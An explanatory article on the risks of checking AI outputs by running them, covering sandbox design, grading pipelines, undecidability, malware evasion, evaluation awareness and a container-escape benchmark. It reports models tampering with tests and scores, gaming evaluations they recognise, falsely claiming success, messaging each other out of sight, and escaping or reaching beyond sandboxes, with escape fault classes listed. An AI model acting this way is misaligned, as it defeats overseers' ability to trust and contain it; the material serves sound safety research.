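# Risks of overseeing AI systems by running their outputs

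## What does it mean to oversee an AI by running what it produces?

Execution-based oversight means judging an AI system's output by running, testing or simulating it. When a language model writes a program, the checker runs the program and sees whether it gives the right answers. When a model works as an agent, issuing commands to a computer over many steps, the checker carries out the commands and examines the results. The main alternative is for a person or another model to read the output and judge it. Running code has become the usual way to check it, because a test gives a definite answer and a machine can repeat it at almost any scale. The drawback is that unvetted code runs on a real computer, usually one that belongs to the checker.

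AI developers have known that running a model's code is risky for about as long as they have had models that write working code. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what running code can reach. The company built it to run generated programs against unit tests, which each check one piece of a program. Researchers saw a risk because generated programs are often wrong and nobody knows the intent behind code from the public internet. They wanted to keep a program from altering the host machine, persisting on it, reading sensitive resources or sending data out. Those concerns still apply, but a model in 2021 typically filled in one function, while the agents that companies test in 2026 may work at a command line for hours.

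### The output, the runner and the grader

A check of this kind has three parts. The tested model produces an output, which may be a patch, a whole program or a long series of commands. The runner is the machine or service that executes it. The grader is the program, model or person that gives a verdict or score based on what happened in the run.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two steps in evaluation frameworks: a solving step, in which the model produces its answer, and a scoring step, in which the framework rates it. If the framework scores the model's code by wrapping it in unit tests and running them, the scoring step executes untrusted code too, and it is easy to forget to protect it. The paper also reports, as an anecdotal observation, that some people in the field run such code on personal laptops with few or no protections.

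Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the tested model's request, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the framework's documentation, warns that even when a sandbox is set up, the grader's own code keeps running in the main evaluation process, with that process's network access. Only the work that the grader explicitly hands to the sandbox runs inside it.

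### Where developers and evaluators use it

Training uses many of these checks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, so training needs a fast way to score attempts. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs of coding agents, with as many as 11,858 in existence at once. Customers of cloud companies can get a smaller version. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documents a grader that runs a customer's Python scoring code with no network access, 2 GB of memory and a two-minute limit. OpenAI has also offered Python graders but is now phasing them out.

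Some developers avoid running the code. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a language model to judge how closely each patch resembled the human-written fix, because managing large numbers of containers had held earlier projects to around 10,000 distinct tasks. This removes the risk of running the code as well as the need for containers. However, it tests for similarity instead of correctness, and a correct patch may not resemble the human-written fix.

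Capability evaluations are where the tested code is most likely to be hostile by design. To test whether a model could break into a computer network, an evaluator gives it a simulated network and runs the model's commands. AISI uses its own toolkit and has helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research adopt parts of it.

In AI code review, a model judges a proposed change to a software project, whether a person or another model wrote the change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole project and run code. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes) a day.

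Reviews of this sort often run as part of continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each proposed change. An example that OpenAI (2025) published for developers starts a review whenever someone opens or updates a pull request. The review job has a key for OpenAI's service and a token that lets it write to the project's pull requests.

Package scanners do similar work on code written mostly by people. A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers download from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The *Package Analysis* project runs each new package in a sandbox and records its behaviour, including the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. Brown and Wheeler (2022) reported in *Introducing Package Analysis* that the project found more than 200 malicious packages in one month.

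### Containers, connections and credentials

Most sandboxes are either containers or virtual machines. A container gives a group of programs its own files and view of the system, but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself expose the host machine. Containers are lighter, which matters when thousands are needed within minutes. The Amazon service uses ordinary containers, and Yan and colleagues state that they do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour on the same machine. AISI also supports containers, and provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

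AISI classifies sandbox isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host machine is shielded, and which other systems the code can contact over the network. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and very weak on another. Outbound access is the usual name for the network connections a sandbox lets running code make to other systems. Many checks need some outbound access, for instance to download packages.

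Code can also reach systems outside a sandbox by using a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. A credential works for any program that presents it, so code that finds one inside the sandbox, and has a connection to a system that accepts it, can access that system without breaking the sandbox's isolation.

A trust boundary is the point where data or code from an untrusted source enters a system that people rely on. Yan and colleagues state theirs explicitly. They trust the training program, the graders and the software that controls the cluster of machines, but not the code that their own models generate.

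### One patch, checked step by step

Suppose an AI submits a patch, a set of changes to a few files that should fix a bug in an existing project. The checker fetches the project's dependencies, builds the project, runs its tests, reads the results and records a verdict. This is close to how coding agents train on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from GitHub projects. In the version that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, the agent issues commands inside a container with no network, and the project's tests determine the reward. Amazon's training program also extracts the finished patch and applies it to a fresh copy of the project in a separate grading sandbox. *One to More, More to One* (2026) explains that a similar design uses a fresh copy so that anything the agent did to the visible tests, installed packages or running processes stays behind in the sandbox where it worked.

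The checker downloads the packages the project depends on, and the patch may have changed that list. NodeSource's *Why npm install can execute code* explains that npm lets package authors attach scripts that run during installation, often for good reasons such as compiling a component for a particular machine. These scripts can access everything the installing process can, including files, network connections and any credentials in its environment. The developer blog coderbyheart describes the usual attack, in which someone steals publishing access to a popular package and releases a version with a malicious script, which then runs on every CI machine that installs it.

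npm changed its default in version 12, released in July 2026. Under the plan in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), install scripts run only for packages that a project has approved, and the same rule covers the automatic compiling of native components. Approved packages still run their scripts, and other package managers have rules of their own. Even professional scanners get caught at this step. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) includes a security company whose scanner installed a booby-trapped package in order to inspect it, and lost credentials to the code inside.

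When a project is built, the build tools follow instructions stored in its files. A patch can edit those files, so code that the AI wrote may run before any test starts. That code could reach the source files, any storage that the runner shares between jobs, and the network and credentials available to the account doing the build.

Some systems fetch dependencies and do much of the building in advance. *LEGO-RL* (2026) packs test dependencies into the saved image from which each sandbox starts. OpenAI described a similar order for its Codex coding agent in 2025: the system loads the container with the code and its dependencies, switches off internet access, and then lets the model begin. Installing third-party packages still requires network access, but it happens before the model's patch exists.

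Tests call the patched code, so the AI's code and the tests commonly run side by side with the same permissions. The patch could then access the test files and the place where results are collected. In the Amazon service, model-generated code runs as root, the account with full rights inside its container. Yan and colleagues restore the official tests before grading. They also leave test-configuration files out of the extracted patch, because an earlier agent used one to bypass the tests.

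The grader can read the results without executing anything from the patch, but it takes in text that untrusted code helped to write, so this step is a trust boundary. Accidents can also make the results misleading. Inspect's built-in sandboxes drop the beginning of output that exceeds 10 MB but still count the command as successful, and AISI warns graders not to expect an error. An earlier version of the Amazon service could report a failed command as a success if a status message arrived in two pieces. Yan and colleagues could not establish how often this happened.

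**Recording the verdict.** The grader records a verdict of pass or fail. In training the verdict becomes a reward, and in CI it may permit someone to merge the change. Recording it requires some form of access, and any code that gains that access, whether or not it is part of the patch, could write its own verdict. During a live check, Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated program on the same cluster could issue commands inside their sandboxes. In a grading sandbox, this would have let the program change the files and the reward. The team now requires a separate token for each sandbox.

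### Four risks, and a verdict that can go wrong without them

The checker's attack surface is every place in these five steps where untrusted input can affect a system. The patch could cause four kinds of trouble there. It could exploit a kernel flaw to get out of its container, which is called a sandbox escape. Its tests could have side effects, meaning lasting changes outside the test, such as sending real emails or writing to a live database. It could exhaust resources that other checks need, by looping forever or filling the disk. Or it could compromise the checking system itself, by stealing the runner's credentials or altering the grader. One event can fall into several of these categories, as when a patch escapes its container to reach the grader.

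Rabin and colleagues wrote 51 small tests for similar risks, which a checker can run inside its own sandbox. The tests try to read environment variables, change protected files, contact outside servers, fill the disk and shut the machine down, among other things. On a working installation of Dyff, an evaluation framework, the tests largely confirmed that the intended limits held. They also revealed exposed environment variables that needed a closer look, since credentials are often stored in such variables.

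A corrupted verdict is a separate problem, because the score can be wrong even when nothing escapes the sandbox. One form is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. NIST, the US standards agency, cites METR's 2025 observation that models modified tests or scoring code, often successfully. *One to More, More to One* separates this from solution leakage, in which an agent finds the real fix in the project's later history and submits it. The leaked patch may work, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have written it.

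Weak tests can produce a wrong verdict even when the AI does nothing deceptive. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports on 873 recorded attempts from a set that developers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report.

The sandbox's settings can also change the result. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference patches (accepted bug fixes) under different conditions. The verdict changed for 15 of them, 11 of those when the sandbox blocked outbound traffic. So a checker who blocks network access for safety may also be changing the scores, and has to confirm that known-good patches still pass.

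### Escape and open access

A sandbox escape occurs when code gets past a limit that the sandbox was meant to enforce. Code that uses a connection, file or credential already available to it has not escaped, even if the people in charge did not know about the access. Reports of AI incidents often use "escape" for any case in which a model under test reached something outside the sandbox, but the narrower sense is more useful.

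The incidents of 2026 include both escapes and the use of internet access that was already open. In the escape OpenAI reported, its agents reached the internet through a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, in the service that supplied them with packages. Anthropic described models that reached the internet "via an open path" left by a misconfiguration, and later counted four such incidents. In the case behind AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluators had deliberately switched on internet access.

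Anthropic's case is hard to classify under the definition because everyone involved meant the sandbox to be sealed, but no mechanism blocked the connection, so the models had nothing to get past. A single incident can also include some behavior that fits the definition and some that doesn't. Before any of OpenAI's agents broke out, some left messages for one another in the package service, using a shared credential the company had given them for downloads.

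Ordinary configuration mistakes can leave network access open. Inspect's automatically generated container settings block the network, but AISI warns that custom settings replace them entirely. Docker, the underlying container software, allows outbound internet access by default, so custom settings that omit the line blocking it leave the network open. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labeled as denying outbound traffic, and all six reached the internet because the component that applied the label did not always install the rule to enforce it.

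The two failures need different repairs. After an escape, someone has to fix the vulnerable software or put a stronger barrier around it. For open access, someone has to run tests inside the sandbox to learn what it permits before the untrusted code arrives. The Amazon service now does this with a probe that tries the network before each grading run. Open access is no less serious than an escape. Anthropic's models needed no unknown vulnerability to get into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic lists weak passwords among the weaknesses the models exploited once they were online.

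## What does running an output reveal that reading it does not?

Reading an AI's output is much safer than running it. In static analysis, a person, another model or an analysis program examines a patch without executing it. Dynamic analysis means running the code, which exposes the checker to any harm it causes, so the checker needs a good reason to do it.

Running a program can reveal problems that reading misses because much of what a program does depends on things outside its text. A patch may call a library whose newest version handles dates differently, or it may give the right answer but take an hour on real data. A reader has to know these facts and work out their consequences, whereas a test run shows the consequences directly. However, a reader can examine the entire program, including the parts that no test will reach.

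### Why no procedure can predict every program

Reading can't always be enough, for a mathematical reason as well. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of a program as its input and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the result is yes, the contrary program loops forever, and if the result is no, it stops at once. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever the procedure predicts. The procedure is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem, and they call it undecidable because no procedure answers it correctly in every case.

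Many other questions about programs are at least as hard as the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell from any program's text whether it correctly sorts every list it receives. For any program P and input x, someone could write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts its list using a method known to work. This new program sorts correctly if P stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. The checker would therefore reveal whether P stops on x, which Turing proved cannot be determined in general.

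Henry Gordon Rice generalised this argument in 1953. The same construction works for any property of what a program computes, so long as some programs have the property and others lack it. (If a program that never returns anything has the property, the argument uses the opposite property instead.) By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether the program has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover features of the text itself, such as its length, or what a program does within a fixed number of steps. For example, a checker can decide whether a program stops within a thousand steps by running it for that many steps.

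Running a program doesn't get around the theorem. A one-minute run on one input shows only what the program does in that minute on that input. If the program is still running at the end, the checker doesn't know whether it will ever stop. Undecidability therefore limits both reading and running code, so the argument for running it has to be a practical one.

### What reading can still settle

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that sometimes returns "don't know", and an overseer can reject any program that gets that result. Many compilers already do this, rejecting programs whose data types they cannot confirm, including some that would have run without error. Linux applies a stricter version to eBPF programs, small programs that users load into its kernel. Before such a program runs, a verifier follows its possible paths and rejects the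 program unless it can show that the program will finish and stay within permitted memory.

Restricting the language helps too. If every loop must have a fixed upper limit, every program stops, and a checker can settle many questions that are impossible to settle for programs in general. Both approaches reject some harmless programs, but this is probably less of a problem for AI-written code than for most software, since a checker can prompt the model to rewrite a rejected program in a form the checker can analyze.

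People who scan for malware can't ask a virus writer for a clearer version. In 2007, commercial scanners mostly searched files for known patterns, while newer research tools tried to work out what the instructions meant. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), tested whether the newer approach would hold up against a determined opponent. They built a tool that rewrites Windows and Linux programs, without needing the source code, so that the programs behave as before but are much harder to analyse. They used it to evade the advanced detectors.

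Moser and colleagues also proved that working out exactly what one of their disguises computes is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. This kind of limit matters even when a problem is decidable, because a scanner can't use an analysis that takes too long to finish. They acknowledged that their disguises fail against an analyst who executes the program, and concluded that dynamic analysis is "a necessary complement" to static detection, but did not suggest that it should replace static detection.

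The 2007 result applies only partly to AI outputs. It concerns compiled programs whose writers want to hide something, whereas a model being tested usually submits source code, and a grader can reject code that is needlessly obscure. Compiled components that come with a dependency are much closer to the 2007 case.

### Is containing a superintelligence undecidable?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) drew a far broader conclusion from the same mathematics. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they argued that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds, because the problem is not computable. A journal published the argument in 2021.

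Alfonseca and colleagues treat the superintelligence as a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world in response. They call R containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that decides whether R will do harm given D. For any program T and input I, one can build a program that runs T on I and then performs a harmful operation. This program does harm exactly when T stops, so a procedure that predicts harm would solve the halting problem. To apply this argument to a superintelligence, they assume that R can simulate any other program and that the state of the world can include any input.

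The core proof, which is the sorting argument with harm in place of sorting, is sound. But its definition of containment is very demanding because the control strategy has to let every harmless program run. An overseer who is willing to refuse doubtful cases has an easier task, which the theorem does not show to be impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation would mean giving up the benefits of the system. This is a fair worry, but the undecidability result does not establish how many useful actions a cautious overseer would have to block.

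The argument also treats containment as a matter of prediction, but a sandbox can block an action when the program attempts it, without predicting anything. In the proof, the harmful operation is an explicit step in the program, so an overseer could intercept it without knowing in advance whether the program would reach it. Real harm is harder to intercept because it isn't explicitly marked. A message that persuades an employee to hand over a password, for example, may look like any other message. That difficulty has little to do with the halting problem.

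The argument also doesn't depend much on intelligence. An ordinary web browser can run arbitrary programs too, so no procedure predicts everything a browser might do. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident in practice that nothing terrible will follow. They doubt that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence. Their doubt seems reasonable, but it would have to be based on the system's abilities and goals, which the theorem doesn't cover.

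The busy beaver puzzle shows how hard prediction is even for tiny programs. It asks which program, among all those of a given size that eventually stop, writes the most marks on its tape. The general problem is undecidable. At one point, about 40 candidates with only five internal states remained that people believed would run forever but had not proved would do so. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case and used a computer to check the proof. So people can settle many individual cases of a problem that is undecidable in general.

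### Checking a proof instead

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is routine, because a computer only has to confirm that each step follows from the rules. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) bases a security method on this difference. The host, the system that will run the code, publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The producer sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The host uses the program and the policy to work out the exact logical statement the proof must establish, then checks whether it does. The host runs the program only if the check succeeds.

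The host doesn't have to trust the producer, or anyone who handled the program on the way. If someone alters the program, either the proof no longer matches and the host refuses the program, or the altered version still obeys the policy. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the host refuses even safe programs if they lack a valid proof. The producer has to find the proof, which is the hard part. For AI-written code, the producer is the model, which could write the proof along with the program.

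A proof shows only that a program follows the stated policy, so a program proven to obey a memory rule can still do the wrong thing. Memory rules have exact definitions, but a requirement like "fixes the bug that the customer reported" usually doesn't, and someone has to turn it into a precise statement before any proof can begin.

Lean, a programming language and proof checker, can handle much richer statements. A user might state that a function always returns a sorted list with the same items as its input, and then supply a proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, nobody needs to read it, but someone still has to read the theorem and check that it means what they intended.

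Compiling a Lean file can run code from the file, so checking a proof this way does not avoid the dangers of running untrusted code. People usually write proofs as brief instructions, which programs called tactics expand into the elementary steps that Lean's kernel accepts. A file can define its own tactics and commands, and Lean executes them during compilation with whatever access the user's account has. A malicious file could therefore tamper with the user's computer, or with what Lean reports, before the kernel has checked anything.

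The chapter on validating proofs in Lean's reference manual places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. It recommends fairly light checks for honest work, such as looking at which unproved assumptions a theorem relies on, and a tool called comparator for untrusted work. The person checking the proof first writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator then compiles the submitted solution inside a sandbox and exports the finished proof as data. The kernel checks this data outside the sandbox, and comparator confirms that the proved theorem is the one in the trusted file.

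The exported proof is the trust boundary in this arrangement, so the verdict doesn't depend on how the submitted code behaved during compilation. Lean users still need a sandbox for that step. The code might waste the checker's time or attack the sandbox, but it could get a false theorem accepted only through a flaw in the kernel or the tools around it.

### How much of a program shows up in a run

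Most AI outputs come without a proof, so the checker runs them and observes what happens. The best measurements of how much a run reveals come from malware research, because security companies routinely run unknown programs in sandboxes. In *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues ran 100,000 Windows programs, about 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each and recorded every basic block that executed. A basic block is a short sequence of instructions with no branches.

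Of the blocks in the programs' own code that ever ran, 98% had run within the first two minutes. The total grew by only 0.2% between the tenth minute and the fifteenth. Half of the programs finished within a minute, but those that lasted the full 15 minutes followed the same pattern, with over 90% of their blocks appearing in the first minute. The programs kept making requests to the operating system at a steady rate after that, but mostly from code that had already run. The first two minutes were also the most useful to a classifier that the team trained to recognise malware.

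This is good news for commercial sandboxes, which run programs only briefly. Küchler and colleagues submitted a harmless probe to measure their run times, and the 32 sandboxes that picked it up ran it for between 30 seconds and four minutes. AlphaGalileo's *Optimizing Sandbox Execution Time to Improve Cyber Threat Intelligence Collection* summarises a later study of 111,747 malware samples, which recommended a run time of three to five minutes.

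But the 98% is a share of the code that ran during the test, which Küchler and colleagues estimated was only about 22% of each program on average. The figure for legitimate programs was similar, at 24%, so low coverage is normal and doesn't mean that a program is hiding something. A program may be waiting for a command from a server, or for a user to click a button. One family of banking malware looked for particular programs to attack, found none on the test machine, and quit.

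The 98% figure is less reassuring for two other reasons. The team discarded about a tenth of the samples because they did too little, and these would have included any malware that detected the sandbox and shut down. The result also depends on what researchers measure. In a 2011 experiment that Küchler and colleagues cite, researchers ran malware for up to an hour and saw only 23.6% of the network destinations in the first five minutes. A checker may therefore need to run a program far longer to learn what it contacts than to classify it.

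Tests of AI-written code are limited in the same way. A passing test is evidence only about the code it ran with the inputs it used, so patches in the audit of training attempts described earlier could pass their tests and still be wrong.

### Programs that act differently under analysis

A run can also miss behaviour because the program was written to behave well when it detects signs of analysis. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021, *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*) measured how common this is by running more than 180,000 Windows programs under a tool that recognises 53 documented ways of detecting or hindering analysis. More than 40% of the malware collected in 2020 used at least one of them, up from about 30% in 2016. *A systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors* found a smaller rise, of 12%, across 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019.

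These figures count programs that contain such a technique, and some of those will have shown their harmful behaviour anyway. Maffia and colleagues also found that legitimate software commonly uses four of the techniques for innocent reasons. Küchler and colleagues cite a narrower 2014 measurement by the security company Symantec, in which 18% of samples would not run in a virtual machine. The share of malware that evades a given sandbox is probably well below 40%, though it varies greatly between sandboxes.

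Analysts can respond by running a program in several different environments and comparing what it does. A difference is only a hint, because programs behave differently on different machines for many reasons. *Demystifying Behavior-Based Malware Detection at Endpoints*, a 2024 paper, notes that recordings of the same malware from two different computers often have little overlap. Analysts can also make the test machine look more like a real one, but this tends to conflict with keeping it isolated. Sometimes the resemblance grows without their effort. Maffia and colleagues found that one kind of check had become less common, probably because ordinary business computers had come to resemble the machines that analysts use.

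Malware that behaves differently under analysis has to contain the instructions for doing so, and a careful reader may find them even if no run triggers them. This is a good reason to both read and run code that an AI has written.

### Models that suspect a test

Reading is less help when an evaluator is testing an AI agent. The model chooses each step during the run, and its choices depend on billions of numerical settings that nobody can read like source code. The evaluator mostly has to run the agent and watch what it does. If the agent behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, its test record may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

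Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness, and it has become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 also gave the 96% figure in its report on the findings. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months.

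A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can believe it without acting differently. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal activity, and that a judge model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or of whether it made the model behave better or worse.

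It isn't obvious whether a test will make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations with the same models in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective moved scores substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective moved them in the other. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model that misjudges what a test is about may fail it for that reason alone, which would make the test too pessimistic.

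A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They may also be consistent with what Hsu and Arnesen found, since the added sentence revealed roughly what the test was measuring.

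A model that recognises a test can also make its capability score misleading. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its correct answers in those cases are not evidence of skill at searching.

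All of this makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret, but bad behaviour is still important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating it this way in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model they studied often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, but its justifications for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

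### What 300 clean runs are worth

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A model that fails 1% of the time or more would therefore produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this bound, so 3,000 clean runs give a bound of about 0.1%.

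Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how much use the system gets. At that rate, OpenAI's code reviewer, which was handling 100,000 pull requests a day, would fail 1,000 times a day. To bound the rate at one failure a day, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of real use. If the evaluator repeats one task 300 times, the result is a bound for that task and provides very little information about others. A program that misbehaves only on an input the tests never include will pass no matter how many tests are run.

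Evaluation awareness can weaken the bound in the same way. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and that this happens in 96% of test runs but never in real use. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and the AISI figure doesn't show that any model is like this. Only 12 of the 300 runs would then reveal how the model normally behaves. Twelve clean runs give an upper bound of about 22%, and a model that fails in a fifth of real cases would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 300 runs. Ten times as many tests, all clean, would lower the bound to about 2.5%. If the model suspected a test every time, no number of clean runs would give a bound.

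## How well do sandboxes hold the models tested in them?

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret, so the sandbox has to contain the model whatever it does. Its strength depends on how it separates the tested code from the host (the machine the sandbox runs on) and whether someone has set it up correctly. In 2026, researchers measured how often models can break out when told to and how often they leave without being told to.

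### What separates the code from the host

To read a disk or open a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor enforces this by keeping ordinary programs out of the kernel's memory. The four common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in which software handles these requests.

In a process sandbox, the code runs on the host like any other program, and the host's kernel checks its requests against a list of rules, such as one that lets it write only to one folder. The code still shares the kernel, the disk and usually the user's account with everything else on the machine. A rule that permits too much or a flaw in the kernel will break the separation between the code and the rest of the machine. The developer Willison (2026) noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses Seatbelt, the process sandbox in macOS, when it runs locally.

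Trusted programs on the host can also defeat a process sandbox by acting on files that the sandboxed code wrote. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, describes research by the company Pillar Security in which an agent wrote such a file and a trusted program later ran it. The agent was allowed to write the file, so this was not strictly an escape, but the command still ran outside the sandbox.

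A container also relies on the host's kernel, which can limit the memory and processor time the container uses and the files and programs visible inside it. Linux divides the powers of the root account into capabilities, and a container normally gets only a few of them, so root inside a container can do much less than root on the host.

Containers can fail in several ways. Whoever configures one may give it access that the kernel would otherwise block, for example by sharing a folder of the host's system settings. The runtime, the software that starts containers, has high privileges on the host, and a bug in it can pass those privileges to the code inside. A kernel flaw is worse because it can expose every container on the machine.

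gVisor, a system from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs in user space, where ordinary programs run, and handles most of the container's system calls itself. It makes a much smaller set of requests to the host's kernel, which the container still shares indirectly. Code that exploits a bug in gVisor usually lands in a tightly restricted process and needs another flaw, this time in the host's kernel, to get any further. Anthropic uses gVisor for Claude.ai, according to Willison.

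A program called a hypervisor divides a physical machine into several virtual machines, or guests, each with its own kernel. The tested code shares the hypervisor, the processor and the memory chips with the host. To escape, the code must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the devices it emulates, such as a disk or network card. Code can also extract secrets from other guests without escaping, by measuring small timing differences in the hardware they share.

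Large AI providers typically use gVisor or small, fast virtual machines, while many open-source agents and developer tools use ordinary containers, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor at minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

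None of the four does much about access that someone has left open, which is one reason Anthropic tries to keep credentials out of its sandboxes.

### Breaking out on request

Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well models can break out of containers. AISI announced it in March 2026, and the team presented it at the machine learning conference ICML later that year.

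A test of this kind could easily cause the harm it is meant to measure, so the team nested one sandbox inside another. The model works at a command line in a container, which runs inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. A file on the virtual machine's disk holds a secret string that the model can read only by getting out of the container. A model that submits the exact string has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine. Checking the string also means that the grader doesn't have to rely on the model's own report, which matters because DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts.

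The benchmark has 18 scenarios, each with a known fault that the team put there deliberately:

- Four involve Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. In one of them, an account has permission to create new containers with more access than its own.
- Eight involve the runtime or the container's settings, including excessive privileges and two old bugs in runc, the program that starts most containers.
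- Six involve the kernel, including well-known Linux bugs from 2016 to 2022 and a container that can see the host's running programs.

Experts rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, which ranged from under ten minutes to two hours. Each model was told that it was in a container and had to get out, but not which fault to look for. It had five attempts at each scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt.

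GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 18%, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Success rates fell steeply with difficulty. On the seven scenarios rated 3 for difficulty, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped 40% of the time (95% confidence interval 26% to 56%), and no model escaped in any scenario rated 4 or 5. These figures imply that Opus 4.5 escaped in essentially every attempt at the six easiest scenarios.

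The easiest scenarios are probably the most important in practice, because they involve configuration mistakes that developers do make, such as giving a container full privileges or access to the container software's controls. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such mistakes arise easily in hastily built test systems and prototypes.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same amount. This trend is an average over many faults, and a model might fail at a particular one until its budget reached some threshold and then succeed. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a failure with 100,000 tokens doesn't rule out a vulnerability. Many attempts cost only about $1, so an attacker could afford a large number of them. An evaluator who sees no escape in a few short attempts has learned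 very little about what the model could do with a bigger budget.

The team also told two of the models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which fault was present. With small budgets this helped both a great deal, so much of the difficulty at those budgets lay in finding the fault. With larger budgets it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard scenarios but made little difference to GPT-5.

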